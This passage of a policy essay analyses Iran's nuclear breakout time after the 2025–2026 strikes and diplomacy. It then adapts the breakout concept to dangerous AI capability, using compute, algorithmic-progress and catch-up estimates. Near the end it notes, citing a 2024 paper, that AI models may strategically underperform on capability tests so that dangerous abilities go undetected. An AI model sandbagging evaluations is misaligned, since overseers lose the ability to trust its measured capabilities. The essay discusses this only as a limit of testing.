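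The memorandum set no limit on centrifuges and did not specify how far Iran had to dilute its uranium. Iran Watch's *The U.S.-Iran MoU* pointed out that Iran might keep a large stock at a lower enrichment level, such as 5%. If Iran diluted all 440.9 kg of its 60% uranium to 5% with natural uranium, it would get about 6,100 kg, doubling the stock it last had at that level. For a plant with 5,000 SWU a year, breakout time would rise from 11 days or less to about two months, compared with 13 months if Iran had only natural uranium. The two-month figure is lower than the earlier estimate of four months from 5% uranium because that estimate assumed tails of 0.3%. With this much feed, Iran could leave 1.5% in the tails, as Sharp assumes, and roughly halve the enrichment work.

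Acton criticised the memorandum for hiding disagreements in vague language. The memorandum did not define the status quo, so Iran could have dug out its buried uranium and called the work environmental protection. He compared the memorandum with a 2003 agreement to suspend enrichment, which collapsed within a year because Iran and the European governments disagreed about whether it covered making centrifuge parts. The JCPOA, by contrast, set out its limits and the means of checking them in 159 pages. An unnamed American official told critics of the memorandum that the understandings between the two sides mattered more than the text.

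The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) was more favourable to the memorandum. It agreed that the memorandum did not block Iran's routes to a bomb, but valued it for stopping the fighting and reopening talks. That was a reasonable defence of an interim document, though the defence depended on the ceasefire holding.

The ceasefire lasted two weeks. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the Strait of Hormuz and retaliated. Negotiators had met in Lucerne on 21 and 22 June, and met again in Doha at the end of the month despite the strikes, but Iran said that they had not discussed the nuclear issue in detail. Trump had suggested that he would accept a 15-year suspension of enrichment instead of a permanent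 ban. Iran wanted a shorter suspension, and it wanted to keep the diluted uranium, which Trump still seemed to want shipped abroad.

By the autumn the two sides were mostly arguing about how to restart the talks. In late September Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, offered to reopen the strait and resume nuclear negotiations within seven days, according to Anna and Madhani's *Iran proposes a deal to reopen the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The United States would first have to lift its naval blockade, waive sanctions on Iranian oil and observe a ceasefire that included Lebanon. Trump rejected the offer but sought more indirect talks on an amended version, Geo News reported in *US, Iran return to indirect diplomacy as Trump rejects proposal* (2026).

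The uranium stock remained in dispute. At the end of October, ANI (2026) reported a draft framework under which Iran would send its highly enriched uranium to a third country or reduce it. On 5 November, Iran sent a nuclear proposal through Qatar but said it would discuss the proposal only after Washington met seven demands, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future*. Six days later, RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council had again ruled out any transfer abroad.

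On 29 November Araghchi reported no progress in talks with the United States, according to Webindia123's *No new developments in talks with US* (2026). On 5 December he still called the June memorandum an "available basis" for negotiations, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). The strait was closed and the American blockade continued. On 8 December he said the memorandum was off the agenda and Washington was considering a new Iranian plan based largely on it, according to Dunya News' *Islamabad memorandum no longer on agenda, send new proposal* (2026). He said that if the United States accepted the plan, talks on a final agreement could resume and cooperation with the IAEA would become possible. The two governments had still not agreed on any limit to Iran's centrifuges or uranium stock.

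## What military strikes did to Iran's timeline

In 12 days in June 2025, Israel and the United States wrecked nearly all of Iran's working centrifuges, far more than 15 years of sabotage had. Nobody disputes that the damage lengthened Iran's breakout time, which had been about a week. But published estimates of the delay ran from a few months to many years, because officials were measuring different things and could not be sure whether Iran could still reach its roughly 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%.

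### The earlier strikes on Iraq and Syria

Supporters of bombing usually cite two Israeli raids. In June 1981 Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France in 1976, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor in Syria that North Korea had built. Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, argued that neither country ever fully resumed its programme. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* disputes this. An article quoted by the blog Duck of Minerva credited the 1981 raid with permanently ending Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions.

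Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid triggered a secret Iraqi weapons programme that had not existed before. It also forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead of relying on a reactor, which was harder and slower. The programme was grossly inefficient, yet ten years after the raid Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped the programme.

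The raid's supporters can still argue that it gained time, if Iraq would otherwise have made plutonium at Osirak during the 1980s. The political scientist Dan Reiter doubts this. He thinks the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and that Iraq would probably have lost its fuel supply if it had tried. If he is right, the raid created a larger danger than the one it removed. Syria is a better example for supporters of such strikes, since no one has shown that it restarted its programme, but a civil war began there less than four years after the strike.

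Two raids provide little evidence, but Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities since 1941. In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann studied whether such attacks, including wartime ones, delayed nuclear weapons development. They found that several had, though not always the famous ones, and doubted that future attackers would find such favourable conditions. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* adds that a strike may halt a programme temporarily, but a state with advanced nuclear capabilities may respond by intensifying its efforts.

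Iran's nuclear programme in 2025 was far more advanced than Iraq's or Syria's had been. Each of those had depended on one imported reactor, while Iran made its own centrifuges and already had a large stock of enriched uranium.

### What the June 2025 strikes destroyed

Israel's strikes began on 13 June at Natanz, where they destroyed the pilot enrichment plant and the building that supplied the site's electricity. The underground plant there held 102 of Iran's 126 cascades, and the loss of power alone could have damaged them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes*. Israel also bombed the conversion plants at Isfahan, including one that made uranium hexafluoride for the centrifuges and another that Iran had equipped, but never used, to make uranium metal.

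On 21 June the United States dropped 12 of its heaviest conventional bombs on the buried plant at Fordow and two on Natanz. Fordow had far fewer centrifuges than Natanz but mattered more for a quick breakout. In the previous quarter it had produced 166 kg of 60% uranium, compared with 19 kg at the Natanz pilot plant.

Israel, the United States and a growing number of outside experts agreed by July that the strikes had damaged or destroyed all of the roughly 18,000 working centrifuges at the two sites, according to The Irish Times' *Some of Iran's enriched uranium survived attacks, Israeli official says* (2025). Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, examined satellite images five months after the war and concluded that Iran could not enrich uranium in any significant way or make many centrifuges. The hexafluoride plant and the centrifuge-parts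 factory at Karaj were still in ruins, and Iran had made minimal progress rebuilding.

The United States hit the entrances to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran kept much of its uranium enriched to 60%, with cruise missiles but did not try to destroy the tunnels themselves. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) reports that General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, told senators that American weapons could not reach the tunnels. Iran also kept its engineers' knowledge and any centrifuges it had stored elsewhere.

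The strikes removed most of Iran's capacity to enrich uranium but undid little, if any, of the enrichment it had already done. In early 2025, its operating centrifuges had a combined capacity of about 43,800 SWU a year. The table shows how much of that capacity Iran would need to keep or restore to enrich enough uranium for one bomb within a year.

| Best uranium available | Work for one bomb | Share of early 2025 capacity needed |
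|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,400 SWU | 12% |
| 5% stock | 1,670 SWU | 4% |
| 60% stock | 156 SWU | 0.4% |

If Iran had owned only natural uranium, destroying 88% of its enrichment capacity would have left it with a breakout time of a year. But Iran also had uranium enriched to 60%. The attackers therefore had to destroy 99.6% of the capacity for the same result, because about 30 IR-6 centrifuges could do the remaining enrichment in a year.

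### Why the damage estimates disagreed

President Trump said immediately that the strikes had obliterated the programme, and later that they had set it back by decades. Three days after the American attack, the press obtained a Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) assessment that put the setback at a few months (Croucher, 2026, *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*). The table lists the main estimates since then. The 2025 estimates come from Davenport's account, and the later ones from PISM's *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026) and Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*.

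| Date | Source of the estimate | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2025 | DIA | a few months | setback to the programme |
| 25 June 2025 | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "many years" | setback to Iran's ability to build weapons |
| 29 June 2025 | Rafael Grossi, IAEA | a "matter of months" | time to resume enrichment |
| 2 July 2025 | Pentagon | one to two years | setback to the programme |
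| Reported March 2026 | CIA | at least 12 to 24 months | time to a first warhead |
| Reported May 2026 | US intelligence agencies | nine months to a year | time to a weapon |
| August 2026 | James Acton | less than a year | time to a bomb |

The DIA had low confidence in its assessment, which it based on limited early information, according to CSIS. The Pentagon's figure came from a later intelligence report, so it probably deserves more weight. Israel's estimate of "many years" applied only if Iran did not regain access to its nuclear material.

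Grossi's estimate is compatible with nearly all the others, because Iran might restart a few cascades within months and still take years to replace what it lost. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said it would take years to rebuild Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. She may well be right, but Iran doesn't need three large sites to make one bomb. The Arms Control Association complained that officials never made clear whether they were comparing Iran with its earlier enrichment capacity or with its earlier ability to build a weapon.

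A setback is also different from the time Iran still needs to build a weapon. If Iran needed six months before the strikes and they set it back by a year, it would need 18 months after them. The Pentagon did not explain which it meant by "one to two years". If it meant the time remaining, its estimate matches the CIA's and nearly overlaps with the nine months to a year that other officials gave.

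### The American estimate of time to a weapon

Before the June strikes, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could enrich the uranium and build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year. Three people familiar with the assessments said in May 2026 that it had not changed since, Arab News reported. The strikes therefore added about six months, which is closer to the DIA's disputed "few months" than to its critics' claims.

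This estimate covers the full time to a weapon, of which breakout would have taken only about a week in early June 2025. Since the strikes, it is unknown how that time divides between making the material and building the device. If the device still took three to six months once the material was ready, the new total leaves about six months for making the material. But Iran could work on both at once, in which case breakout could take most of the year without changing the total. If the strikes mainly slowed work on the device, breakout might take only weeks. The amount of warning could therefore vary widely for the same total.

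The estimate also starts from the day Iran decides to build a bomb, so it doesn't shrink as time passes. The May report came ten months after the June strikes. If Iran had started on a weapon straight after the strikes, it would have been close to having one by then. The agencies still put it nine months to a year away, which is what they would estimate if Iran had neither started nor done much rebuilding.

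Two months of a much larger war, which began on 28 February 2026, did not lengthen the estimate. American forces had mostly attacked conventional weapons, Iran's leadership and its arms industry. Israel hit several nuclear targets, including a uranium-processing plant in late March, but few important ones remained that bombers could reach. Brewer pointed out that Iran still had all its nuclear material, as far as anyone knew.

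### Two scenarios for breakout time

CSIS published two breakout scenarios after the June 2025 strikes. In one, Iran can use its whole stockpile. In the other, it has lost the uranium enriched to 20% and 60% and must start with material enriched to 5% or less. Both assume that Iran has thousands of centrifuges in storage.

| Step | 60% stock recoverable | 20% and 60% stocks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Restore centrifuge production | not needed | 6 to 12 months |
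| Install cascades | 9 cascades in about 6 weeks | 15 to 20 cascades in 10 to 12 weeks |
| Enrich enough for one bomb | 5 to 10 days | 1 to 2 months |
| Published breakout time | 1 to 3 months | at least 6 to 12 months |

Enrichment in the first scenario would take about a week. It requires 156 SWU of work, and nine cascades of about 170 IR-6s have a capacity of roughly 7,650 SWU a year, at 5 SWU a year per machine. Installing the machines takes most of the time, and other governments might notice that work before enrichment began.

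The steps in the second scenario add up to between nine and 17 months if Iran takes them one after another, so the published range is a minimum. Even that minimum depends on stored centrifuges, because 15 to 20 cascades would need about 2,550 to 3,400 of them and CSIS assumes that Iran's damaged factories could make only 75 to 100 a month. If none of the stored centrifuges had survived, Iran would need more than two years to make enough.

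The scenarios differ in more than the uranium, because only the second includes a delay for restoring production. If Iran had the same nine cascades in both, installation and enrichment would take about seven weeks with the 60% uranium and about four months with the 5%. With only 200 IR-6s, enrichment alone would take two months with the 60% uranium and 20 months with the 5%. The 60% uranium matters more when fewer centrifuges survive, and after strikes that destroyed most of them, it probably matters more than anything else.

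Bombing centrifuges also cannot stop Iran from using the 60% uranium directly in crude devices. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Scientific American (*U.S.’s and Israel’s war with Iran leaves uranium stockpiles uncertain*) that Iran could build several with "significant" yields, but that the likely foreign response might make this a bad choice.

### Where the uranium is

In March 2026 Grossi said more than half of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% was at Isfahan, according to PISM. The Institute for Science and International Security put 265 to 287 kg there and up to 80 kg at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz, Ynet reported. One bomb takes about 46 kg, so Isfahan would have enough for five or six, Fordow might have enough for one, and Natanz would have enough for at least one.

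The United States considered sending troops to seize the uranium at Isfahan. PISM thought a raid would need nuclear specialists, heavy equipment and at least a battalion to protect them while they dug. Even if the raid succeeded completely, Iran would still have enough 60% uranium at the other sites for three or four bombs, though that material is probably harder for Iran to reach. Fordow's four tunnel entrances were still under debris in mid-May 2026.

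Isfahan is more accessible. Albright and colleagues found that one tunnel entrance appeared open in an image from 20 November 2025, and that Iran had built thick barriers in front of it, apparently to stop cruise missiles. American agencies reportedly believe Iran can still reach the stock through a narrow opening. But as of August 2026, recent satellite images showed no sign that Iran had tried to retrieve the material or resumed enrichment.

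Israeli officials said in July 2025 that they would almost certainly detect an attempt to recover the uranium and would have time to attack again, according to The Irish Times. If so, the warning period could include the time Iran would need to dig out the uranium and install centrifuges, which is far longer than the week or so needed for enrichment. On 5 December 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the United States knew where the stockpile was and called its intelligence "exquisite", according to i24NEWS's *CIA chief* (2026). Three weeks earlier, the IAEA still could not verify the stockpile, Reuters reported. Both statements can be true, since the CIA does not depend on inspections. But Ratcliffe offered no public evidence, and other governments cannot check such a claim before deciding whether to support another attack.

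### What the estimates may miss

Israel killed at least 14 nuclear scientists in June 2025, some of whom had worked on Iran's weapons programme before 2004. Their deaths would affect work on the device, not breakout time. David Albright told Arab News that the deaths made it much less certain that Iran could build a bomb that worked as intended: "knowledge can’t be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". Killing so many scientists at once could have a larger effect than the earlier killings, which left American estimates unchanged. The effect would still be hard to express in months, because Iran might finish a device on time but be less sure that it would explode.

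Secretary of State Marco Rubio stressed the loss of the metal plant at Isfahan, saying Iran could not make a weapon without converting its uranium. The Arms Control Association replied that Iran had already made small amounts of uranium metal in a laboratory and might not need a specialised plant. The loss of the hexafluoride plant matters more in the long run, because without it Iran cannot turn newly mined uranium into centrifuge feed. However, Iran already has more than enough feed for a first bomb.

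Rubio also argued that the destruction of Iran's air defences had reduced the nuclear danger, because Iran could no longer protect its sites while rushing to build a bomb. This is a good argument about usable warning, since attackers who don't have to suppress air defences first can act sooner, which leaves them a larger margin within a given breakout time. But it doesn't apply to sites that are too deep to bomb, and Iran can repair its defences. CSIS noted that Iran had previously taken about seven months to restore its S-300 missile batteries.

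Hidden centrifuges could shorten the timeline by more than these losses lengthen it. *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain* (Norman, Peled and Ward, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reported that Israeli intelligence thought Iran had moved thousands of them into tunnels about 2 km south of Natanz in the autumn of 2025. Albright thought a transfer was likely, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says*. If the report is right and the machines work, Iran has roughly the reserve of centrifuges that both CSIS scenarios assume.

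A later satellite study, CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, could neither support nor refute the Israeli claim. It found more road traffic at Pickaxe Mountain in 2026 than in any earlier year, but so much continuing construction that the site was probably not ready to enrich uranium. The centrifuges may be there only for protection. The tunnels are an estimated 80 to 100 metres deep, and the heaviest American conventional bomb reportedly penetrates about 60 metres. Fordow was also too deep, so the attackers aimed at its ventilation shafts, but nobody has publicly identified a similar weak point at Pickaxe.

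In early November 2026 Trump said that American forces could deal with the mountain within an hour. Croucher expected the argument over what had survived to last much longer. Blocking the entrances would delay Iran only until it dug them out, so the United States might have to strike repeatedly. CSIS called bombing Iran every few months unsustainable.

These estimates don't include how the strikes affected Iran's desire for a bomb. Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that American agencies believe the new supreme leader wants nuclear weapons far more than his father did, whom Israel killed on the first day of the 2026 war. Much of their information dates from before that war, and Mojtaba Khamenei had not appeared in public since an Israeli strike wounded him. Ratcliffe thinks the Revolutionary Guards are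 in charge. According to the report, Khamenei sees less value in a crude device and wants a warhead that would fit a long-range missile. That would take longer to build, so other governments could have more warning than if he settled for a crude device, even if he is more determined than his father to have a bomb.

Iran does not appear to have rushed towards a bomb since June 2025. Satellite images of the bombed sites suggested to PISM that Iran was in no hurry. In mid-November 2026, *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, by Stephen N R, found no verified evidence that Iran had used the absence of inspectors to advance towards a weapon. A former adviser to the supreme leader had just suggested enriching to 90% for naval propulsion, though. Only seventeen months had passed by then, however, and Iraq's secret programme made little progress until six years after the raid on Osirak.

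## Calculating a breakout time for dangerous AI capability

Some researchers who want governments to be able to halt AI development have borrowed the idea of breakout time. For AI, it would be the time a developer or a state would need to reach a capability threshold, a stated level of AI ability treated as dangerous enough to require action. Possible thresholds include the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon and the ability to do AI research without human help.

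*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines breakout time as the time a country would need to "develop dangerous AI capabilities or do certain AI activities", probably in breach of an agreement. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that favours a global halt to frontier AI development. The "activities" include making advanced chips and building secret data centres, so the definition covers several breakout times. Barnett and Scher ask how long China or North Korea would take to produce an advanced chip, and how long breakout time needs to be, but leave both questions to later research.

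*AI breakout time*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, proposes measuring how long "a skilled team with capacious resources" would need to get from the best permitted models to gravely dangerous ones. It would then set the limits of an AI pause so that this took at least two to three years. The proposal is modelled on the 2015 Iran deal, which the essay describes as keeping Iran a year from having a bomb. In fact, the year covered only the time needed to get enough fissile material for one. An AI estimate would depend just as much on the choice of end point.

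### Matching the parts

Neither work gives a formula, but as an illustration, an analyst can adapt the nuclear one by replacing each part with its nearest AI equivalent. Training compute here means the total number of calculations used to train a model.

| Nuclear calculation | Nearest AI equivalent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity | Capability threshold | Nobody knows how much training reaches it |
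| Centrifuge capacity | Computing capacity | The same chips do ordinary commercial work |
| Stock of enriched uranium | Existing trained models | Copying a model does not use it up |
| Separative work still needed | Training compute still needed | Better methods reduce it every year |
| Building the device | Further training and tools | This step may itself create the dangerous ability |

A trained model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Whoever holds the weights benefits from all the compute used to produce them, much as Iran's uranium enriched to 60% stored the work of its centrifuges. But Iran would use up its uranium in making bombs, while a developer can copy weights as often as it likes. Some developers also publish their weights, so anyone with enough chips can start from those models. *AI breakout time* puts the best of them only six to eight months behind the leading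 private models.

The work is also distributed differently. Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early, and the last steps are quick. Training compute for leading language models, however, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of running estimates from a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. If each year's leading run uses five times as much compute as the last, the newest uses four times as much as all the earlier ones combined. By this measure, a developer close to a threshold may still have most of the computation ahead of it.

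*AI breakout time* argues that the last part will nevertheless go faster, with the step from 80% to 100% taking less time than the step from 60% to 80%, because existing models already help researchers build their successors. A larger job can take less time if the workers improve quickly enough. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers two limits on this acceleration. A fixed supply of computing power restricts how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation could take months. The paper finds plausible ways around both, mainly because better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. If that continues, an AI breakout would speed up as it went on, whereas a centrifuge doesn't work any faster once the plant has enriched some uranium.

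The last row of the table is the loosest match, because a developer can give an existing model new abilities by working on it further, whereas a bomb-maker gains no extra uranium by working on the device. A language model first learns from a huge body of data, in what developers call pre-training. Post-training then teaches it to reason or follow instructions, and software tools let it act. Until around September 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Researchers then found ways to improve models' reasoning with much more post-training.

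### The arithmetic

The adapted formula is:

breakout time = training compute still needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per second × share of capacity used)

Suppose that reaching the threshold takes 10²⁶ operations, and that a developer has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that training uses 40% of their capacity. Together they complete 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second and would reach the threshold in 25 million seconds, or about 290 days. If better methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds, the time falls to about 96 days.

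Leading developers have far more chips than that. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, chips that each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Huawei's large site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of that capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, or the equivalent of some 105,000 H100s.

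Training runs have grown too. The largest that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A newer figure, nearly 10²⁷ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, comes from a New York Times article cited in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026). The table keeps the 40% assumption and supposes that a whole site works on one run.

| Training compute needed | Comparable run | 1.5 million H100s | 105,000 H100s |
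|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | the example above | 2 days | 4 weeks |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | 10 days | 4.5 months |
| 10²⁷ | GPT-6 Astra | 19 days | 9 months |
| 10²⁸ | none known | 6 months | 7.5 years |

A developer with the largest site could therefore repeat the largest reported run in under three weeks. Repeating older landmark runs would take far less time. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site at the time could train the equivalent of early 2023's leading model more than 20 times a month.

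These times cover only the final training run, and most of the work comes before it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 2.2 million). OpenAI split its compute that year roughly evenly between R&D and serving customers. In 2024, most of its R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, says companies use these experiments to find out "which training recipes work best".

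A run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 33 days with half of OpenAI's 2025 capacity. If the experiments needed three times as much compute as the run, the two together would take about four and a half months. A rival that stole or copied the finished recipe could skip most of the experiments, much as Pakistan and Iran saved time by copying centrifuge designs.

A state without a suitable data centre would also have to build one. Epoch AI puts the build time for a gigawatt-scale site at about two years. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites 12 months for the fastest such build now planned, and about four months for the fastest construction of any frontier data centre so far. For such a state, training might take less time than construction, just as enriching its 60% uranium would now take Iran less time than installing the centrifuges.

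Existing models can shorten the time much more than extra chips can. Suppose the smaller site in the table already had a pre-trained model of GPT-6 Astra's size and needed only post-training to reach the threshold. If post-training took a hundredth as much compute as pre-training, the old ratio, the site would need less than three days instead of nine months. If it took a tenth as much, the site would need four weeks. Nobody knows which ratio a particular dangerous ability would require, so the value of this "stock" is much harder to state than that of a kilogram of 60% uranium.

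### How fast the required compute falls

Iran's breakout time changed only when Iran or its opponents acted. An AI breakout time would shrink even if the developer did nothing, because other people's research keeps reducing the compute needed for a given ability. The estimate depends heavily on the speed of these gains in algorithmic efficiency.

For years, the standard estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026) gives three estimates between about threefold and fourfold a year, one of them a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) got much higher figures using models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several capability levels, it tracked the least compute any model had used to reach that level. This minimum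 fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how the levels were combined. For the following year it expected about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between two and 200.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with a range of twofold to 50-fold. The table applies these rates to the smaller site, where a run of 10²⁷ operations would take nine months today.

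| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for the same ability one year later |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.5 months |
| 3 times | 3 months |
| 10 times | 4 weeks |
| 20 times | 2 weeks |
| 50 times | 6 days |

The range is so wide because the evidence is poor. Companies rarely disclose training compute, and tests soon become too easy to track a trend for long, so analysts often fit trends to a handful of models. An Epoch AI article found published error ranges from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author also concedes that one of his own papers assumed every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, and that correcting this might make the rate as much as nine times slower.

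A follower also might not get the whole gain. Much of the improvement seems to come from better data, including distillation, in which developers train a new model on the output of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the stronger model's performance with 3% of the compute. But distillation requires access to the stronger model, and it helps a follower approach the leading models more than overtake them.

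Other improvements work best in large training runs. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, switching from an older design to a modern transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Those runs were tiny, and it is uncertain whether the saving keeps growing up to the scale of GPT-6. If it does, a state with few chips would gain less from published research than the table suggests.

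Rapid progress also means that a developer may finish a training run sooner by starting it later. If the effective speed of training improves by a factor g each year, any run longer than 1/ln(g) years would finish earlier if it started slightly later, because the delay would shorten the run by more than the time spent waiting. Epoch AI used median estimates of threefold yearly improvement from algorithms and 1.35-fold from chips, and got a limit of 8.6 months, which matches the formula.

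If the compute needed fell threefold a year, a state with an entry of 7.5 years in the table of training times could wait 23 months, train for 11 and finish in less than three years without buying more chips. If it fell tenfold a year, the state could finish in 20 months, training only for the last five. Simple division therefore greatly overstates long AI breakout times. There would also be no large training run to detect during most of the actual breakout.

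### The unknown threshold

Analysts of Iran's nuclear programme disagree by up to 40% about how much weapons-grade uranium a bomb needs. For AI, nobody knows how much compute a dangerous ability needs, even to within a factor of ten. If it might need anything from 10²⁷ to 10²⁹ operations, the breakout time at the largest site ranges from 19 days to more than five years, and better data on chips would do little to narrow that range.

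Compute does not even reliably indicate which of two models is more capable. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because post-training offered better returns. Transformer notes that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

The leading AI companies mostly define their thresholds by what a model can do, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. This is sensible because the danger comes from the model's abilities, not the number of calculations used to train it. But testing a model against such a threshold usually shows only whether the model has reached it. To estimate a breakout time for a model that hasn't, the company would also need to know how much more training it would take to reach the threshold.

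*AI breakout time* names two dangers, fully autonomous self-improvement and the ability to carry out biological attacks. Their breakout times could be very different, and a single figure would have to be the shorter of the two. *AI breakout time* guesses that full self-improvement was one to two years away at the pace of September 2026. If that is right, governments could have met its target of two to three years only by drastically restricting chips or having the most capable models destroyed.

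### What tests and forecasts can add

Capability tests avoid the problem of converting compute into ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many of them into one score, and the best models' score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models have improved by six points a year. The industry would reach a threshold 20 points above today's best model in 17 months at the faster rate and in 40 months at the slower.

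The score is also uncertain. Epoch AI puts o1-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model of 2024, at about 137, with a range of 133 to 138. At the current rate, models take four months to gain five points. More importantly, nobody has identified a score at which models become dangerous, and a biological attack might depend on one skill rather than on the many that the index averages.

Task length is easier to interpret. The research organisation METR times skilled people on software tasks and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. In February 2026 it estimated 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, more than double the 6.5 hours for GPT-5.2 two months earlier. Developers have released stronger models since. If the threshold were a task of one working month, or about 160 hours, the length would have to double three and a half times from Opus 4.6's level. Counting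 from February, that would take seven months if the length doubled every two months, or two years if it doubled every seven months.

This measure suits AI research better than biology, because so much of AI research is software work. Even in AI research, a model that succeeds half the time on well-defined tasks might fail at a real project, where nobody has written down what counts as success.

Tests can also overstate or understate a model's abilities. Developers can overstate them by tuning a model to do well on familiar tests, which Epoch AI thinks should make analysts slightly more sceptical of fast progress. For a warning system, understatement is more dangerous. Testers may not find the prompts or tools that bring out an ability, and Barnett and Scher cite a 2024 paper on models that strategically underperform in tests. They add that it is unclear whether early signs will always precede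 dangerous abilities. Unlike an inspector who measures a uranium sample and finds nothing enriched above 5%, a tester who finds no dangerous ability may only have failed to draw it out.

A breakout estimate concerns what an AI developer could do if it decided to hurry. Forecasts of AI progress can't replace it, because they predict what will happen if developers carry on roughly as expected. For a leading developer, a forecast might still serve as a rough upper limit, since a determined effort should not take longer than business as usual. But that limit is loose, as Barnett and Scher expected AI capable of catastrophe within "years to decades", a much wider range than the one to two years that *AI breakout time* gives for self-improvement.

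Forecasters can be much more precise about compute. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (September 2025) asked whether anyone would train a model using at least 10²⁷ operations before June 2027. A year later, GPT-6 Astra had almost reached that level. Such questions have clear answers, but the answers don't show whether the resulting model can do anything dangerous.

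### Distance to a rival

Even if the threshold for dangerous capability is unknown, breakout time can be measured to another developer's level. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country that stops advancing and a follower that secretly continues. Breakout time ends when the follower reaches the level at which the leader stopped, so the calculation does not require a danger threshold.

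The follower advances both by its own research and by learning from the leader. The second source dries up as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. If research speed is constant, the catch-up time is:

T = ln(1 + u)/δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and u is how many times faster it initially advances by learning than by its own research. Gan takes a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With those values, u is about 3.9 and δ is about 13% a month, so roughly 80% of the follower's progress initially comes from learning from the leader.

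If the follower gets enough new chips to double the speed of its own research, its catch-up time falls from 12 months to about eight. A second doubling cuts it to about five. Doubling a centrifuge plant would halve the enrichment time, but here the saving is smaller because the follower does not learn from the leader any faster. In Gan's full model, research also speeds up as the follower's AI improves. Catch-up then takes 8.6 months if the follower starts after a year of mutual restraint, and 5.7 months if it starts after two.

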